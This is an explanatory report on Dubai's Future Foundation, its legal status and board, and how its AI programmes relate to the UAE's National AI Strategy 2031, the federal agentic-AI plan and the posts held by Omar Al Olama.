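# The Dubai Future Foundation and the UAE's national AI programme

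## What is the Dubai Future Foundation, and which level of government does it belong to?

The Dubai Future Foundation is a government body of Dubai, one of the seven emirates that make up the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It studies long-term trends, tries out new technology, trains officials and hosts large public events. Artificial intelligence is one of its subjects. Dubai's Crown Prince, Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, chairs its board.

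The Foundation belongs to the government of Dubai, not the federal government. It can be mistaken for a federal agency because several of its trustees are also federal ministers, including Omar Al Olama, the Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence.

### The federation and the emirates

Each emirate has its own ruler, government and budget. *The Constitution of The United Arab Emirates*, in the official English text from UAE Legislation, establishes a Federal Supreme Council of the seven rulers as the country's highest authority. Each ruler has one vote, and a substantive decision needs five, including those of both Abu Dhabi and Dubai, so either can block it alone. The Council elects a President and a Vice President from among its members. The President appoints a Prime Minister with the Council's approval, and appoints the other ministers on the Prime Minister's proposal. The Prime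 Minister and the other ministers form the federal Cabinet, which drafts federal laws and the federal budget.

By custom, though the constitution does not require it, the ruler of Abu Dhabi is President and the ruler of Dubai is both Vice President and Prime Minister. The current rulers are Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan of Abu Dhabi and Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum of Dubai. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid signs some documents as head of the federal Cabinet and others as ruler of Dubai, and official notices usually show which role he is acting in. The phrase "in his capacity as Ruler of Dubai" means he is acting for the emirate.

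Article 120 of the UAE constitution gives the federation exclusive power over fields including foreign affairs, defence, currency, telephone services, education and public health. Article 121 gives it the exclusive power to make laws in further fields, including banking, company law and copyright. The emirates have authority over everything else. Neither article lists AI, so authority over it depends on what people use it for. For example, federal law determines whether a developer may train a model on copyrighted books, while Dubai has authority over software that sorts permit applications in one of its municipal offices. If the Federal Supreme Court finds that an emirate's law violates a federal one, the emirate must correct it.

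In practice, Dubai has its own electricity utility, public health system and authority for private schools, although Article 120 assigns all these fields to the federation. In an overview of UAE federalism, Julie M. Simmons describes the constitution as a compromise between emirates that wanted a more centralised state and emirates that wanted to keep their autonomy. Among the founders, Sheikh Zayed of Abu Dhabi argued for centralisation, while Sheikh Rashid of Dubai traditionally opposed it.

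Public money is also divided between the emirates and the federal government. Each emirate owns the oil and other natural resources in its territory. The federal budget draws on federal taxes and fees, income from federal property, and a contribution from each emirate. A rich emirate can therefore set up a large institution and pay for it from its own treasury. Abu Dhabi did this with Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a research university whose legal basis is Abu Dhabi Law No. 25 of 2019, published in Abu Dhabi Government's *The Official Gazette* (2019). G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, builds AI models, cloud services and data centres. The federal government's own AI body is the AI Office, the office of the Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, which Al Olama has headed since 2017.

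### A law about a museum

The Foundation began as the Dubai Foundation for the Museum of the Future, a research institution set up to oversee the museum. Sheikh Mohammed, as Ruler of Dubai, created both in August 2015 by issuing Law No. 19 of 2015. Emirates 24|7 reported that the institution would have corporate status, financial and administrative autonomy, and the legal capacity to do its job. It could therefore own property and sign contracts in its own name. The museum alone was a Dh500 million (about $136 million) project. Sheikh Mohammed also wanted the institution to oversee several research centres working on the problems of future cities, according to The National.

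Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid renamed the foundation the following year, but newspapers disagreed about which name was new. In The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid renames Dubai Foundation of the Future*, the museum foundation becomes the "Dubai Foundation of the Future". Gulf News, which identified the measure as Law No. 6 of 2016, reversed the old and new names. The body's present name shows that The National had the order right. On 24 April 2016 Sheikh Mohammed launched the Dubai Future Foundation as an "independent research endowment foundation" (Dubai Protocol, *Mohammed bin Rashid adopts Dubai Future Agenda and launches Dubai Future Foundation*, 2016). The legal body therefore dates from 2015, but it got its current name and wider brief in 2016.

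Press accounts of Law 19 describe the Foundation's museum, research centres, board and legal personality, but mention no power to direct another emirate or a federal ministry. Each emirate is sovereign in its own territory in all non-federal matters, so a law that Sheikh Mohammed issues as Ruler of Dubai cannot bind Sharjah or Abu Dhabi. Anything the Foundation does for the federal government needs another legal basis, such as a Cabinet decision or an agreement with a ministry.

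The Foundation's formal statements of purpose are about Dubai. The vision on its website is "To Make Dubai a Leading City of the Future", and its more recent slogan is *Drive Dubai 10 Years Ahead*. Its aims sometimes extend to the whole country, as when its chief executive, Khalfan Belhoul, writes in *Message from our CEO* of making "Dubai and the UAE" a world hub of innovation.

Two sources of the Foundation's money are on record, both from Dubai. A companion law, No. 20 of 2015, created an "innovation dirham", a fee of Dh10 (just under $3) on transactions with a number of government agencies. The proceeds were to support the museum and its projects, as the chairman of the board decided. At the 2016 launch, Sheikh Mohammed approved a Dh1 billion (about $272 million) Future Endowment Fund, attached to the Foundation, to invest in fields of strategic interest to the UAE. These figures are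 good evidence of where the money first came from, but they are a decade old and neither is an annual budget, so they are a poor guide to current spending.

### The board and the chief executive

The ruler of Dubai appoints the board of trustees by decree. Sheikh Mohammed issued the current decree, No. 10 of 2025, again in his capacity as Ruler of Dubai, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid issues decree to restructure the Board of Trustees*. Since 2015, Sheikh Hamdan has been chairman and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the federal Minister of Cabinet Affairs, has been his deputy. Al Gergawi is also managing director, and Al Olama is deputy managing director.

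The Dubai Future Foundation's *Our Board of Trustees* lists fifteen people. Five hold federal posts: Sheikh Hamdan, the Crown Prince, who is also Deputy Prime Minister and Minister of Defence; Al Gergawi; Al Olama; Ohood Al Roumi, Minister of State for Government Development and the Future; and Huda AlHashimi, a deputy minister of Cabinet affairs. The other ten head organisations in Dubai, including the police, the roads authority, the electricity and water utility, the tourism department, the space centre and the regional arm of the ports company DP World.

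The heads of the roads authority and Dubai Health sit on the board, so the Foundation has direct access to them when it wants to test a driverless vehicle or a diagnostic tool. The federal ministers on the board bring a different kind of access, but their presence does not make it a federal body, because the ruler of Dubai appointed them to it. He is also the UAE's Prime Minister, and in that role he proposes federal ministers to the President.

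Belhoul is the Foundation's chief executive, not a trustee. He still held the post when he opened its big event of 2026 with a speech, which the Dubai daily Al Bayan covered in *خلفان بلهول* (2026). He divides the Foundation's work into four business units. One imagines and studies the future, another spreads knowledge about it, a third builds skills for it, and the fourth designs and speeds up projects.

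### Units and events

The public knows the Foundation better by its centres and gatherings than by those four units. The main ones are these:

- The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence promotes the use of AI in Dubai's government, and it launched the Dubai AI Seal, a scheme to classify and verify AI companies in the emirate, as the Dubai Future Foundation announced.
- Dubai Future Labs does applied research, chiefly on robots and other autonomous machines.
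- The Museum of the Future, which opened in 2022, shows visitors imagined versions of the coming decades.
- The Dubai Future Forum is a conference for people who study the future professionally, and its 2025 edition drew 2,500 of them from 100 organisations, by the count of the Dubai Media Office.
- Dubai Future Week is a four-day public festival of talks, workshops, contests and exhibitions, which the Foundation held for the first time from 18 to 21 November 2026.

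Only the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence is devoted entirely to AI. Dubai Future Labs needs AI for its machines. AI is one of many themes at the museum and the two gatherings, although the Foundation has also advertised a separate week of AI events for April 2025.

The museum's legal position has become more complicated since 2015. Gulf News' *Dubai enacts new law to expand Mohammed bin Rashid Global Initiatives* reports that a later Dubai law lists the museum as an affiliate of another of the ruler's foundations, a humanitarian one. The Dubai Future Foundation still uses the building for its events.

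Dubai Future Week gives a fair idea of how the Foundation treats AI. Belhoul explained that the organisers arranged the programme around five questions (how people will live, think, innovate, feel and do business) instead of industries, because AI will overlap with health, and science with identity. The programme also included an international AI challenge and a national robotics competition. A month earlier, in Al Bayan's *دبي تحوّل استشراف المستقبل إلى فرص ومشاريع* (2026), the deputy chief executive, Abdulaziz Al Jaziri, listed the Foundation's priority fields for investment. AI came first, followed by health technology, education technology, finance, robotics, advanced computing, biotechnology, clean energy, space and infrastructure.

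Al Jaziri also said that the Week should lead to projects whose effects can be assessed. So far the public figures measure only activity. More than 25,000 people came, and government and private organisations signed 12 partnership agreements, according to Gulf News' *Sheikh Hamdan puts people at centre of Dubai's future*. Al Jaziri had forecast more than 10,000 specialists, whereas the later figure seems to include the general public. It will take a year or two to see what the agreements produce. The next Week is due in November 2027.

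### What kind of body this is

A ministry has powers over a whole field of government. In the UAE, those powers come from federal statute, above all *Federal Law No. (1) of 1972* (UAE Official Gazette, 1972), and each minister has a seat in the Cabinet, where draft laws begin. The Foundation has no such field of its own. Some of its trustees are also ministers and sit in the Cabinet in that role.

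The Foundation does not appear to have a regulator's power to compel people. By contrast, the law on Dubai's Economic Security Centre obliges individuals and organisations to cooperate fully with the centre and sets fines of Dh10,000 to Dh500,000 for violations, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed issues Law on Dubai Economic Security Centre*. Reports of the Foundation's law contain nothing similar. The AI Seal comes closest to regulation, since customers may trust a company less without it, but it is a certificate, not a licence to trade. The Foundation can still influence rules that others make. Its Dubai Future Fellowship recruits business leaders to help shape the emirate's policies and regulations, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches Dubai Future Fellowship*.

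The Foundation is harder to distinguish from a research funder. A typical research funder collects proposals, has experts judge them and pays universities to do the work. The Foundation has an endowment, and since 2022 it has run a research and development programme for Dubai that makes grants. But grants are a small part of what it presents to the public. It mostly introduces a government department with a problem to people with an idea, arranges a trial and publicises the results. Its influence depends on persuasion and on the rank of its chairman.

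Outsiders most often confuse the Foundation with Digital Dubai, the emirate's digital government authority. Dubai created this authority in 2021 by merging the bodies in charge of online government services, public data, statistics and electronic security. Digital Dubai maintains the systems that let residents pay fines and renew documents through the city's app. Those systems have to work every day, whereas the Foundation can run trials that might fail.

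The work of the Dubai Future Foundation and Digital Dubai overlaps at the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence. The Centre encourages departments to adopt AI, and those that do will usually need government data and shared platforms, which are Digital Dubai's responsibility. So a Dubai official with an AI project may well deal with both organisations.

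## What does the National AI Strategy 2031 say, and what part does the Foundation play in it?

The National AI Strategy 2031 is a federal plan to make the UAE one of the world's leading countries in AI by 2031. It does not mention the Dubai Future Foundation, but the Foundation's work in Dubai overlaps with much of it, mainly the parts about public services, training and the country's reputation.

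The federal government announced the strategy in October 2017. Al Olama's AI Office seems to have finished the text in late 2018, since the document describes a pilot project from that year and preparations for a summit in 2019. The Cabinet adopted the strategy on 21 April 2019, according to Dubai Protocol's *UAE Cabinet adopts National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2031* (2019). As Prime Minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid chaired the meeting in Abu Dhabi.

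### Eight objectives and five sectors

The UAE Government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031* has eight objectives, each with a few proposed measures:

1. Build a reputation as an AI destination. The main measure is a national brand, "UAI", with a seal of approval for safe and ethical AI.
2. Make the UAE more competitive in priority sectors by using AI there. The government would fund or arrange pilot projects.
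3. Develop a "fertile ecosystem" for AI companies, with an accelerator for start-ups, incentives for foreign firms and help with exports.
4. Adopt AI in government services, and fund the best ideas for using it on national problems such as obesity and road deaths.
5. Attract and train talent. The plans include free public courses, AI training for all senior government leaders and extra training for 2,000 science and technology graduates a year.
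6. Bring leading researchers to work with industry, through a "virtual" national institute, visits by well-known thinkers and an open library of research in English and Arabic.
7. Provide data and infrastructure, including a data-sharing programme with a common standard.
8. Ensure good governance and regulation, with a national review of ethics, data management and cybersecurity, and an international panel on AI like the one on climate change.

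The five priority sectors are energy and other resources, logistics and transport, tourism and hospitality, healthcare, and cybersecurity. The AI Office left finance and construction off the list, although it expected some of the largest gains there. It included tourism partly because AI that serves visitors well could spread to other customer services. It expected the priorities to change as the economy matured.

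Few of the measures outside training have a numerical target or a deadline. It is much easier for an outsider to check whether the UAE has trained 2,000 graduates in a year than whether its AI ecosystem has become fertile.

### Who carries out the strategy

The AI Office is responsible for most of the measures. It arranges partnerships, trains officials, supports start-ups and surveys the country's research. Before the Cabinet adopted the strategy, the Office had paid for research on an algorithm that detects tuberculosis in X-rays. An entry on the website of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, titled *UAE National Strategy for AI* (2025), also names the Office as responsible for both writing and implementing the strategy. The UAE's own contact point supplied the entry.

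The AI and Blockchain Council oversees the strategy's implementation. The Cabinet formed it in March 2018, according to Lexis Middle East's *The UAE at the Forefront of the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2031*, and its members represent all the emirates and the federal government. In one place, the strategy's English text has the Council "overlook" implementation "throughout all emirates", but a later passage uses "oversee", which is clearly what the AI Office meant. Dubai Media Incorporated's *Mohammed bin Rashid* calls the overseer the "Emirates Council for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Transactions", apparently another translation of the same name.

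The strategy gives the Council no power to give orders to an emirate's government and no budget to persuade one, so "throughout all emirates" is weaker than it sounds. The strategy relies on cooperation between local and federal bodies. Dubai can therefore pursue, and has pursued, the same objectives through its own institutions, at its own pace and under its own brand.

### The Foundation's absence from the text

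A search of the full text of the National AI Strategy 2031 finds no reference to the Dubai Future Foundation. The word "foundation" occurs only as an ordinary noun and as a label in a diagram. The strategy doesn't mention MBZUAI or G42 either. MBZUAI's absence is unsurprising, because its founding law dates from 2019, after the AI Office had drafted the strategy. But the Foundation had existed under its present name since 2016, and the strategy does mention other Dubai bodies. Its healthcare section, for example, discusses a Dubai Health Authority genomics programme.

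Because the strategy does not name the Foundation, it is fair to conclude that it gives the Foundation no formal mandate. The omission is much weaker evidence that the Foundation has no role in practice. The text allows for local bodies it does not name, and a later Cabinet decision or agreement could have given the Foundation a task. The Foundation's main AI unit, the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence, opened only in 2023, after the strategy was published.

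The Centre and the federal National Programme for Artificial Intelligence also organised the AI Retreat of June 2024 together, according to the Dubai Future Foundation's *AI Retreat 2024 Hosts Four Intensive Roundtables on AI Integration* (2024). The one-day meeting brought together about 2,500 experts, officials and business people. A shared event is a modest form of cooperation, but it shows that the two levels of government work together on AI outside the strategy's formal arrangements.

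### The Dh335 billion figure

In his foreword to the strategy, Al Olama wrote of "up to AED 335 billion in extra growth" (about $91 billion; AED and Dh both mean UAE dirhams). This figure is an estimate of the maximum, not a forecast. The AI Office's team started from the national accounts, estimated how far the technology of the time could automate each industry, and assumed that every industry would automate to that limit. The UAE's output would then be 26% higher, which implies a starting figure of about Dh1.29 trillion.

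The calculation leaves out how quickly companies would adopt AI and what adoption would cost them. The sum isn't tied to a date, although the foreword puts it next to the goal for 2031. It was an upper limit for the technology of 2018, not a prediction. AI can now do far more, so it is no longer a good upper limit.

The strategy also cites an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI will contribute Dh353 billion to the UAE's GDP by 2030, or 13.6% of the total. This figure is a forecast based on yearly productivity growth. The two numbers look alike, but the AI Office called the similarity "almost a coincidence".

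Belhoul wrote in a 2025 foreword that AI could contribute "nearly 14% of GDP by 2030", which seems to be PwC's estimate rounded up. That forecast dates from the time of the strategy, so its reappearance in newer documents doesn't show that the UAE is on course to meet it.

### How the Foundation's work matches the objectives

The Foundation's AI programme follows the Dubai Universal Blueprint for AI, which Sheikh Hamdan launched in April 2024 to speed up the use of AI in the emirate. According to Dubai Protocol, he wanted it to add Dh100 billion a year to Dubai's economy and raise productivity by 50%. Both targets serve D33, an agenda for doubling the size of the economy in a decade. The Blueprint is an annual plan, and its first phase included a chief AI officer for every Dubai government body and a programme to attract data centres, according to Gulf News' *Sheikh Hamdan announces launch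 of Dubai Universal Blueprint for Artificial Intelligence*.

The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence implements the Blueprint. The Foundation set up the Centre in June 2023 with Digital Dubai, the Dubai Media Council and the electricity and water utility.

The Foundation best serves the strategy's objective of using AI in government services. In 2023 the Centre asked Dubai's government bodies for problems that generative AI might solve, and brought in companies to build trial solutions over eight weeks. The Centre's *DCAI Impact Report* (2024) lists 33 government bodies and 72 pilots. By June 2024, 22 bodies had chief AI officers. A second round ended in December 2025. Over 20 government bodies had submitted 105 possible uses, and the solutions shown included an assistant for call centres and a system for positioning ambulances, according to Dubai Media Office's *DCAI showcases new wave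 of AI solutions transforming government services*.

The Foundation also does a lot for the UAE's reputation in AI, though under Dubai's name. Its Dubai AI Week in April 2025 attracted more than 30,000 participants, a third of them students, according to Dubai AI Week's *Outcomes of the Week* (2025). The first companies received the Dubai AI Seal that week. The strategy had proposed a similar seal for the whole country, with separate levels for public bodies, private companies, institutions and products, while the Dubai seal is for AI companies in one emirate.

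Start-ups benefit from the accelerator rounds because they keep all their intellectual property and meet officials who might buy from them. The Foundation also runs a programme for AI start-ups with the investment firm Antler. The programme received 10,000 applications in its second year, up from 2,000. In a February 2025 memorandum of understanding, IBM agreed to mentor start-ups, give technical talks and publish joint papers with the Foundation. The two also planned a "sovereign cloud and AI innovation centre" in Dubai, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Future Foundation, IBM join forces to make Dubai global AI hub* (2025). A sovereign cloud keeps data and computing under local control. Al Olama attended the signing, but the announcement linked the agreement to D33 and the Blueprint, not to the national strategy.

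The Foundation's training has aimed to teach basic skills to large numbers of people. One Million Prompters, launched in May 2024, set out to teach a million people in three years how to write good instructions for AI systems. The Centre also planned to train 1,000 government employees. These courses suit the strategy's plans for the public and for officials, but the strategy also calls for specialists who can build AI systems, and a short course in prompting will not train many of them.

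On governance, the Foundation and Digital Dubai developed an AI policy for government entities and launched it during Dubai AI Week. The policy requires AI in government to be explainable, centred on people and able to work with other systems. The idea came from the 2024 AI Retreat. The policy covers Dubai's own departments, while the Council is responsible for the strategy's national review and the AI Office for the plans for an international panel.

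The match is less close for the priority sectors. The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence's *15 AI Use Cases in Government* (2025) includes cases in healthcare and in customs and logistics, but none in energy or cybersecurity. The Centre's pilots start with a problem in a government department, so they are an indirect way to make an industry such as oil more competitive.

The Foundation contributes least to research and to data and infrastructure. It gives some research grants and has a robotics laboratory, but it has nothing on the scale of Abu Dhabi's MBZUAI. Digital Dubai is responsible for Dubai's public data. The largest infrastructure project announced at Dubai AI Week was a Dh2 billion data centre, which the telecoms company du will build and run with Microsoft as its partner. The cloud centre planned with IBM would increase the Foundation's contribution to infrastructure if the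 partners build it.

### Measured results

Most of the Foundation's published results are counts of activity. The Centre's first annual report lists government bodies, pilots, companies, speakers and guests, but has no figures on whether any service became faster or cheaper. The number of pilots is also slightly uncertain, because the Centre later put it at 75, after a trial period of three months instead of eight weeks, and didn't explain the difference.

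*15 AI Use Cases in Government* presents none of the three "key successes" listed in a press text about it as a measured result. According to the press text, which TahawulTech published as *Dubai govt achieves major efficiency gains through AI*, AI helped Dubai's government recover 300% more lost items, make its multilingual texts 94.6% more accurate and value property 85% more accurately.

The lost-property figure describes a future system that "will triple" the number of returned items (tripling is an increase of 200%, not 300%). The Arabic edition more cautiously calls the gain expected. The 94.6% figure comes from a technology company's website and is the accuracy with which software read a medieval Latin script. It is not an improvement and is unrelated to Dubai's government. The Centre wrote only that Dubai "can" improve property valuations by "up to" 85%. These figures cannot show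 whether any of the pilots worked, though some may well have.

The *Dubai State of AI Report*, which Digital Dubai produced with the Foundation, came out the same week. It covers more than 100 uses of AI in Dubai's government, many already in operation and others still in development, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed reviews first edition of Dubai State of AI Report* (2025). This is better evidence of adoption than a list of pilots. But the two organisations were reporting on a programme they run, and they picked uses they considered "high-impact", so the report doesn't reliably show how often such projects succeed. It also includes a forecast that AI will add over $64 billion to Dubai's economy by 2030, as Economy Middle East reported, which is about two thirds of PwC's estimate for the entire country.

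The Foundation's study with IBM, published in June 2026, has the most detailed method. It is about "orchestration" platforms, software that tracks all of an organisation's AI systems and enforces rules on them as they run. About 20% of UAE organisations were implementing such platforms, compared with 12% worldwide, according to Dubai Media Office's *DFF and IBM global study shows UAE ahead of peers*. Only 13% of UAE organisations applied a full governance framework to all their AI projects.

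The lead over the rest of the world is uncertain. The survey behind the IBM Institute for Business Value's *AI in motion* (2026) reached 1,006 executives in 20 countries, 10% of them in the Middle East and Africa. That is about 100 people for the whole region, and the study does not give the number in the UAE. Even if all 100 worked there and were a random sample, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way, which is as large as the lead.

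Another reason for caution is that IBM sells AI governance software and employs four of the study's five authors. The executives also reported their own costs and benefits, and successful companies may be more likely to buy these platforms. Belhoul and IBM's regional manager overstated one result in their foreword. The survey found that organisations with this kind of governance were 13 times more likely to be scaling up AI, but they wrote that these organisations were scaling it up "thirteen times faster". A month later, another IBM study (2026) found that 96% of respondents in the UAE did not fully understand how much they depended on particular AI suppliers, models and infrastructure.

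The AI Retreat of 18 November 2026 was meant to review what Dubai had achieved in AI and set new directions, so it was a chance to publish firmer results. The organisers showed a short film about the previous two years, and Belhoul spoke about turning access to AI into practical value. The heads of Dubai's health and education authorities joined a panel called "Beyond the pilot phase", on how to turn trials into everyday services. Al Bayan's report of the day doesn't give the number of the Centre's pilots that had become everyday services, which would be a better measure of the programme than any of the published figures.

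Dubai may eventually have such figures, because Sheikh Hamdan promised in April 2025 that the emirate would evaluate every government body on how it integrates AI into its work. The national strategy appears to have no public progress report. As of December 2025, more than six years after the Cabinet adopted the strategy, the OECD's form recorded no evaluation of it and no public results.

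## How do Omar Al Olama and other officials link the Foundation to the federal government?

The five federal officials on the Foundation's board have all taken part in the federal government's biggest AI project, a plan to move half of its services and operations to agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction). The Foundation appears to have no formal role in the plan. It is linked to the federal government mainly through people who work for both, above all Omar Al Olama.

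### A minister of state for AI

Al Olama became the world's first Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence in October 2017. In July 2020 his portfolio grew to include the digital economy and remote work. The UAE Government (2025) describes his duties as improving the government's performance by investing in AI, increasing the digital economy's contribution to GDP, and making the UAE a model for remote work.

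A minister of state, unlike a full minister, usually has a portfolio but no ministry. Al Olama's AI Office was part of the Prime Minister's structure. This suits AI, which concerns every ministry, because officials elsewhere find it hard to ignore a request from the Prime Minister's side. The Office could write a strategy, pay for pilot projects, train officials and put proposals to the Cabinet.

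The Foundation does not seem to have had the power to license an AI product or to order a hospital to use one. Binding rules come from higher levels of government. In May 2026 the Cabinet approved the drafting of a federal law on AI in healthcare, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The Cabinet also approved the rules for testing and licensing driverless vehicles that September.

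The AI Office also did not control the federal government's digital services, which the telecoms regulator oversaw, or data protection, which the UAE Data Office handled. On 14 June 2026, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, as Prime Minister, announced a federal Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority. It combines the functions of the AI Office, the UAE Data Office and the regulator's digital government arm, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority*. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026), called it one of the country's "most consequential regulatory moves" in technology. Al Olama chairs the new authority.

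The Authority reports directly to the Cabinet. It now leads the national AI strategy, so it presumably inherits the measures that the strategy assigned to the AI Office. It can propose policies and laws, and it is supposed to align federal and local digital projects. This duty gives Al Olama an official federal reason to deal with Dubai's AI programmes, some of which he already helps to run. However, the announcement mentions no power to overrule an emirate.

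### Who holds which posts

Overlapping office means that one person holds a federal post and an emirate post at the same time. Three men at the top of the Foundation do so:

| | Federal posts | Dubai posts |
|---|---|---|
| Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed | Deputy Prime Minister and Minister of Defence (since 2024) | Crown Prince (since 2008); chairman of the Foundation (since 2015) |
| Mohammad Al Gergawi | Minister of Cabinet Affairs (in the Cabinet since 2006); chairman of the committee for the agentic AI project (since 2026) | Deputy chairman of the Foundation (since 2015) and its managing director |
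| Omar Al Olama | Minister of State for AI (since 2017); Director General of the Prime Minister's Office (since 2023); chairman of the AI and Data Authority (since 2026) | Deputy managing director and trustee of the Foundation; Director General of the Crown Prince's Office (since 2023); chairman of the Dubai Chamber of Digital Economy |

News reports from late November 2026 still give Sheikh Hamdan, Al Gergawi and Al Olama their ministerial titles. Al Olama's other posts are harder to check because his official biographies differ. In a February 2023 reshuffle, Sheikh Mohammed put him in charge of the Prime Minister's Office "in addition to his current duties", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces cabinet reshuffle*. The World Economic Forum's *Omar Sultan Al Olama*, online in August 2026, adds a job at the Dubai Crown Prince's Office, but the UAE Cabinet's *His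 Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama* omits it.

Al Olama's least certain post is chair of the AI and Blockchain Council, which was to oversee the national strategy. His Cabinet biography lists the post but predates the new Authority, and his World Economic Forum biography does not list it. The Authority now leads the strategy, and it is unclear how much the Council still does or whether it meets at all.

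The three men rank in the same order in the Dubai and federal governments. Al Olama, for instance, is Al Gergawi's deputy at the Foundation and directs the Prime Minister's Office, which is part of Al Gergawi's ministry. The men who meet about Dubai projects therefore also work together in the federal government.

In April 2026 the Cabinet also appointed the Foundation's chief executive, Khalfan Belhoul, to the board of the Emirates Development Bank, a federal institution. The board also includes officials from Abu Dhabi and the head of Sharjah's centre for entrepreneurs. In September the Cabinet made the head of Dubai Municipality vice chairman of the Federal Geographic Information Centre, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. So it is ordinary in the UAE for officials to hold both emirate and federal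 posts, though the Foundation has more of this overlap than most bodies, and at a higher rank.

### The federal plan for agentic AI

Sheikh Mohammed announced the plan in April 2026, on the instructions of the President, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed. The federal government is to run 50% of its "sectors, services, and operations" with agentic AI within two years, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. Ministers and directors general will be judged partly on how fast they adopt it. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a Vice President and the President's brother, oversees the work, and Al Gergawi chairs the body that carries it out. Official texts first called this body a taskforce, then an executive committee and later a national committee.

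In May the Cabinet told every ministry and federal entity to form a team under its minister or head. It approved a first list of services to convert, which serve citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. It also approved training for 80,000 federal employees in five groups: leaders, technical staff, specialists, general staff and future trainers.

Later that month the government chose Abu Dhabi's MBZUAI as its "knowledge partner" for the training. Ohood Al Roumi signed the agreement as chairwoman of the federal human resources authority, and MBZUAI's president, Eric Xing, signed for the university, Zawya reported. The courses will teach officials to build, manage and deploy AI agents, with a separate track for senior leaders. On 27 November nine companies joined as training partners, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and the Abu Dhabi firm Presight, according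 to *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026).

Two days earlier, the Cabinet had approved a full strategy for the project. It had also endorsed FedAI, a shared system that gives federal bodies AI models and tools. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) lists the strategy's targets: cutting the time government operations take by at least 50%, running at least 90% of the AI systems on secure government infrastructure, and improving the quality and accuracy of the government's work by 90%.

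These targets will be hard to check. An office that already gets more than 53% of its decisions right cannot become 90% more accurate, because that would take it past 100%. Perhaps the Cabinet meant 90% fewer errors. The announcements also do not explain how to count half of a government, which is the main target. A ministry with one large service and nine small ones could convert only the small ones and report that it had converted 90% of its services. The teams inside each ministry also set their own targets and indicators, so they will partly be assessing their own work.

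### Does the Foundation have a task in it?

The Foundation apparently has no role in the national AI programme. The Cabinet's announcements of April and May give tasks to ministries and federal entities, and the Foundation is neither. The April text mentions it only once, to identify Belhoul in the list of the development bank's new board members. The named training partners are MBZUAI and the nine companies. The announcements are summaries and could omit a small role, but an important one would probably have appeared by now.

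The Foundation is also missing where its speciality, foresight, would fit best. In August more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop to launch the project's strategy track, which includes foresight as one of its seven parts. Al Gergawi's committee organised the workshop, according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026).

The Foundation's trustees, however, have many roles in the project. Al Gergawi runs it, and Al Roumi signed the training agreement. Huda AlHashimi, the deputy minister, spoke for the strategy track at its launch. Al Olama's Authority is responsible for a unified digital government that uses agentic AI. Sheikh Hamdan attended both Cabinet meetings, in April and May, and was present on 27 November when the government presented the first 17 partners in FedAI.

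According to some reports of that event, Sheikh Hamdan announced the partners. He wrote on X that he had "witnessed the UAE Government's announcement", according to TAG 91.1's *H.H. Sheikh Hamdan witnesses 17 partners joining UAE Agentic AI ecosystem*. The difference is small, but it shows how a reader could mistake a federal project for one of Dubai's. Sheikh Hamdan is the Crown Prince of Dubai, and he appears in the photograph and posted the news from his own account, but he attended as the UAE's Deputy Prime Minister.

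The Foundation does run Dubai's separate programme. In October 2026 it launched an accelerator for agentic AI in the emirate's public services, which will assess hundreds of possible uses across 33 government entities, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026). The programme uses the same technology for the same purpose as the federal one, but it covers Dubai's departments, including driving licence offices, rather than federal ministries.

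### What Al Olama has said, and for whom

Between July and October 2026, Al Olama spoke publicly about AI risk several times as a federal minister, once as the President's representative. His views are therefore evidence of federal policy rather than of the Foundation's position.

In July he represented Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed at the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva. Al Bayan reported that he asked other countries to focus on governing AI's effects rather than regulating the technology itself. He argued that success would depend less on owning the most advanced models than on earning people's trust in how they are used. He also wanted countries to prioritise access to technology and infrastructure, according to *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN* (Combs, 2026).

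He was blunter in an October interview with CNBC, saying that the UAE would not "press the brakes" on AI or ask companies to stop. He called its position "cautious optimism". He objected to AI companies calling themselves "labs" because the word makes them sound like charities when they are businesses that want revenue. He would rather debate how to hold these companies accountable than whether the technology is dangerous. He added that the UAE already had its own rules, but that they were not restrictive.

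In the same interview, according to Al Bayan, he responded to worries about recent leaks and break-ins at the labs by saying that people greatly overestimate what AI systems can do. That is an awkward position for a minister whose government is preparing to hand half of its operations to such systems.

About a week later he sounded more careful. He said AI must earn trust, through accountability and oversight that depends on the level of risk, before it gets broader powers to make decisions (Ibrahim, 2026, *Omar Al Olama*). He also warned about autonomous weapons and called on the major powers to agree on how to regulate AI in destructive systems (Christou, 2026, *'Minimise catastrophes'*).

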